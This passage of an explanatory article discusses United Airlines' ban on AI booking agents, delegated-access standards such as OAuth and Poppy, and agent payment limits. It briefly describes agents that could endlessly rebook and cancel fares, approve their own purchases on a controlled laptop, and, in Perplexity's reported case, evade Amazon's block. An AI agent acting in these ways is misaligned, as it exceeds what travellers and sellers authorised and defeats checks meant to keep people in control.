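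Banks also have a commercial motive, and it may be larger than United's. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move household savings out of checking accounts, which pay about 0.1% on average, into alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. The National Law Review cites an estimate that this shift could cost banks $47 billion a year. JPMorgan is testing its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest.

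Banks have been through a similar dispute over budgeting apps, which used to log in with customers' passwords and copy the data they found. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, adopted a rule to replace that practice with controlled connections. A court blocked the rule, and the bureau is now reconsidering it, including whether banks may charge for access. Airlines face no comparable rule, so United can decide whether to build a connection for agents.

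### Retailers and travel sites

eBay's requirement that "buy-for-me agents" get its permission, which Search Engine Journal traces to a January update, is close to United's rule, though it covers a marketplace rather than a single seller. Yelp, which publishes reviews of local businesses, admits agents only if their makers pay for its data-licensing programme. Kirby fears that an AI company will one day charge United for bookings, but Yelp charges the AI company.

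Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy chose to work with Meta. VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026) reports that some Muse users had trouble checking out at Walmart despite the agreement. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety-testing company EquiStamp, explained that agents set off defences that websites built against fraudsters and hackers. If United approves an agent, its security staff will also have to make sure the airline's defences recognise it.

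Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, opened its network to agents. In 2025 it told developers that "buy-for-me" agents must have a person review the order, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more*. Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean* explains that Shopify's default setting now enrols shops in its AI shopping channels and shares their products with Meta. A shop owner who never opened that setting may be selling through Meta's Muse without choosing to. Amazon, which blocked Muse in September, argues that sellers should opt in.

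The Indian Express reported that Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI. Both already rely partly on other companies to send them customers, so another source of visitors threatens them less than it threatens an airline with a strong app. United's ban still applies despite these partnerships, so if ChatGPT books a trip through Expedia from start to finish, Expedia needs to leave out United's flights or get United's permission.

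PYMNTS reports that Airbnb plans to start rolling out its own AI travel agent in the first half of 2027, and that OpenAI bought Odessia, a start-up whose agent planned and booked trips. Some travel and AI companies that are partners today may therefore become competitors.

### Access without a shared password

A seller can let an agent into a customer's account without anyone giving the agent a password. This is delegated access, and many people have used it to let an app read their calendar. Most versions use a standard called OAuth. For a United ticket from Chicago to Los Angeles, it could work like this:

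1. The traveller asks the agent to connect to United, and the agent identifies itself to United.
2. United's app opens on the traveller's phone. The traveller logs in there, so the agent never receives the password.
3. United lists what the agent wants to do. The traveller allows it to search, hold a fare and buy tickets for up to $400, but not to spend miles or change account details.
4. United gives the agent a token, a piece of data tied to those permissions. The token works only with a secret key that the agent also holds, so a thief who copied the token alone couldn't use it.
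5. The agent searches and holds a flight. United checks each request against the permissions and refuses anything outside them.
6. United sends the traveller the airports, dates and total price. If the traveller approves, United issues the ticket.
7. The traveller can cancel the token at any time without changing the password. United can cancel it too.

Meta and Sierra, which makes customer service AI agents, published a first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, in October 2026. Under Poppy, an agent can begin as a guest, which may be enough to ask about a company's returns policy. If the agent needs an account, the customer can sign in on the company's own page and choose whether the agent can only read the account or also make changes, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*. The company decides whether the agent then uses its ordinary web pages,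 a software interface or the company's own AI agent.

In a demonstration, Muse connected to an agent run by the mortgage company Rocket and got one of Rocket's executives a preapproval letter within moments. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* reports that OpenAI, Visa and 33 others have joined Poppy as design partners. The first group also included Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and the rival agent Instinct, so Poppy has uses beyond getting Muse into more shops.

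The draft doesn't provide everything in the seven steps. Customers can choose whether an agent may read or make changes, but detailed limits on particular actions are still only possible additions. Poppy also lets an agent use credentials the customer has already stored with it, an option United would presumably want to refuse.

Other standards can fill some of the gaps. Descope, which sells login software, launched Envoy in November. It combines Poppy with narrower permissions and approval by phone. In the company's example, an agent finds a flight overnight and holds the fare, and the customer sees the airline, times and total in the morning and approves from a phone. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) adds that Envoy's logs record the customer and the agent separately. When a customer shares a password with an agent, the seller's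 records show only the customer.

### Paying within a limit

An agent can also pay without seeing the traveller's card number, as Muse does with one-time cards from Stripe's Link. Newer standards add limits that the payment company or the seller can check.

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. The shopper's card details go to the seller's payment company, which returns a token that works only at that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The seller uses the token to charge the customer. If the token allows $400 at United, an agent can't use it to buy a $600 ticket or a hotel room from another seller, but it can still buy a $300 ticket the shopper didn't want.

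Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published the same month, is mainly meant to prove what the shopper agreed to. In the original version, shoppers who are present sign a digital record of the exact order and price, while those who will be away sign conditions in advance, such as a nonstop flight to Los Angeles on Friday for under $400. The bank receives a separate record showing that an agent was involved and whether the shopper was present.

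Such a record would help with the disputes Shem Malmquist expects, in which a passenger denies having authorised an agent's choice. The airline can show the bank the signed order if it is for Lansing, and the traveller can show that the agent exceeded its instructions if the signed conditions specify Los Angeles. In either case, the airline still can't tell whether the traveller read the screen before signing.

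The standards overlap, and a seller may need to support several. Poppy's backers are considering payment extensions, and the checkout standard UCP, which Stripe also supports, does much of what the OpenAI protocol does. None of these standards limits the use of miles, because miles don't pass through a card network. United would have to enforce any such limit itself, which it can easily do because it keeps the accounts.

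### How this would address United's concerns

Delegated access would deal with most of the dangers that United listed in its announcement, though some would remain:

| Concern | What would change | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposed credentials | The agent gets a limited token instead of a password | Fake login pages, and anything the agent has already read |
| Unintended purchases | The traveller approves each one on United's screen | Careless approval |
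| Account changes | United refuses changes the traveller hasn't allowed | Permissions that are too broad |
| Use of miles | United can leave miles out of the agent's permissions | Little, unless the traveller allows it |
| Check-in rules | United can show the safety notice directly to the passenger | Uncertainty about what regulators will accept |
| Another middleman | United can set conditions for access | The AI company still influences which airline the traveller picks |

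The protection for passwords depends on where the traveller logs in. Meta says Muse's secure storage includes passwords people type into its browser themselves, so if the traveller logged in to United there, the password would be stored on Meta's computers. Logging in through United's app on the traveller's phone avoids this.

Criminals could also imitate the login page. In 2025, when engineers were designing a similar sign-in method for the Model Context Protocol, a widely used way of connecting AI to other software, the notes of one meeting included a warning that it "may raise phishing/social engineering risk", according to TechTarget's *MCP OAuth update adds security for personalized AI*. A traveller used to approving connections may be easier to fool with a fake request. United could reduce the risk by allowing approvals only in its app and telling customers never to follow a login link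 from an agent.

Approving a purchase on United's screen is better than approving it in the agent's chat, because United's system supplies the airport and price. An agent that confused Lansing with Los Angeles couldn't repeat the error in the confirmation. This safeguard works only if the traveller reads the confirmation and the agent can't press the button. An agent that controls the traveller's laptop might approve its own request there, so United should ask for a fingerprint or face scan on the traveller's phone.

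Purchases the traveller does intend can cause a different problem. Jeff Wixted, who manages travel products at the fraud-prevention company Signifyd, told O'Connell that an agent could book a flight and keep looking for a lower price during the 24-hour cancellation period. If a $300 fare fell to $280, the agent could buy the cheaper ticket and cancel the first. Each new ticket would have its own 24-hour cancellation period, so the agent could continue until a week before departure, and Wixted says it might repeat this tens or even hundreds of times.

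People can do this now, but few have the patience. Each cycle saves the traveller a little money, costs United the difference and keeps a seat off sale. Requiring a tap for every purchase would slow the agent considerably. United could also limit how many reservations an agent may hold for one traveller.

The commercial objection is harder to solve with software. Wixted points out that American Express will pay Delta about $9 billion this year under their credit-card partnership, and that airlines can't advertise such cards to a customer who sends an agent. United could require an approved agent to show United's offers and charge no commission. That would make the agent more like United's other middlemen, which operate under contracts, but United still couldn't see why the agent recommended another airline.

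### What it would cost to build

The cost of letting agents in is hard to estimate for an airline the size of United. The airline would need a permissions screen, tokens, an interface for searching and booking, approval requests in the app and staff to handle disputes. United already has some of this, such as its app and its system for sending offers to travel agencies, so most of the new work would probably be in permissions, testing and customer support.

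Buying software from a company such as Descope would reduce that work, and Descope says its customers don't have to rebuild their login systems. Help Net Security names GoFundMe and GoodRx among the first partners, but no airline. Poppy is still a draft, so a company that builds on it directly should expect to make changes.

A cheaper option is to do what Southwest did. Dohop, an Icelandic company that runs booking systems for airlines, launched a ChatGPT plug-in on 24 November (Dohop, 2026). Travellers choose a flight in the chat, then follow a link to the airline's checkout to add bags and pay. Dohop runs more than 15 booking systems for airlines including easyJet and Wizz Air, and says those airlines can switch on the plug-in immediately.

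A search plug-in doesn't need a password or token, and the airline still sells seats and bags on its own page. United could offer one while keeping its ban on agent purchases. This would address nearly all of United's stated concerns, but the traveller would still have to fill in the booking form.

### Whether a ban makes travellers less safe

Boris Kreiman, the agent developer, argues that a ban pushes customers towards pasting their passwords into a "sketchy aggregator". He says an agent that can search freely but needs the customer to tap before it buys would be far safer. He also says that blanket blocks mostly stop legitimate companies, because bad ones find a way around them. He points to the banks, which he says dealt with budgeting apps through tokens, approval of each transaction and spending limits.

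The banks' history gives this argument some support, since many people did share their banking passwords with apps when no safer connection was available. But budgeting apps did something customers couldn't easily do themselves. Someone who can't use Muse on united.com can book the flight by hand in a few minutes, and most people probably will. There are no figures for how many travellers have moved to a riskier service because of United's ban, but the small number of agent bookings suggests that few have so far.

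Kreiman's distinction between good and bad companies is also too simple. Perplexity is a well-known company, but Amazon says it released a version of Comet that got around Amazon's block within 24 hours.

According to VirasoroVirtual, Meta wrote in October that turning away a personal agent means turning away the customer behind it. That's true of a customer who will use only Muse, but others can switch agents or open the website themselves. The seller also has a legitimate interest in which agents customers use, because agents differ in how they store logins, when they ask for approval and how they make money.

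Requiring permission lets United choose which agents to admit. It could admit one that uses tokens and sends every purchase to United's app for approval, and whose developer promises not to charge commission. If customers liked the result, the companies behind Muse, Dots and Instinct would each have a reason to accept the same conditions. United has more bargaining power while several agents are competing than it would if one came to dominate, which is a decent reason to set conditions early.

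That choice would make booking less convenient for travellers. If each airline approved a different agent, someone comparing fares might need three of them, or might give up and use a comparison site. A shared standard such as Poppy would let any agent that followed it apply to every airline in the same way. United could then judge agents by published conditions, which a small developer could meet without negotiating a partnership like Walmart's with Meta.
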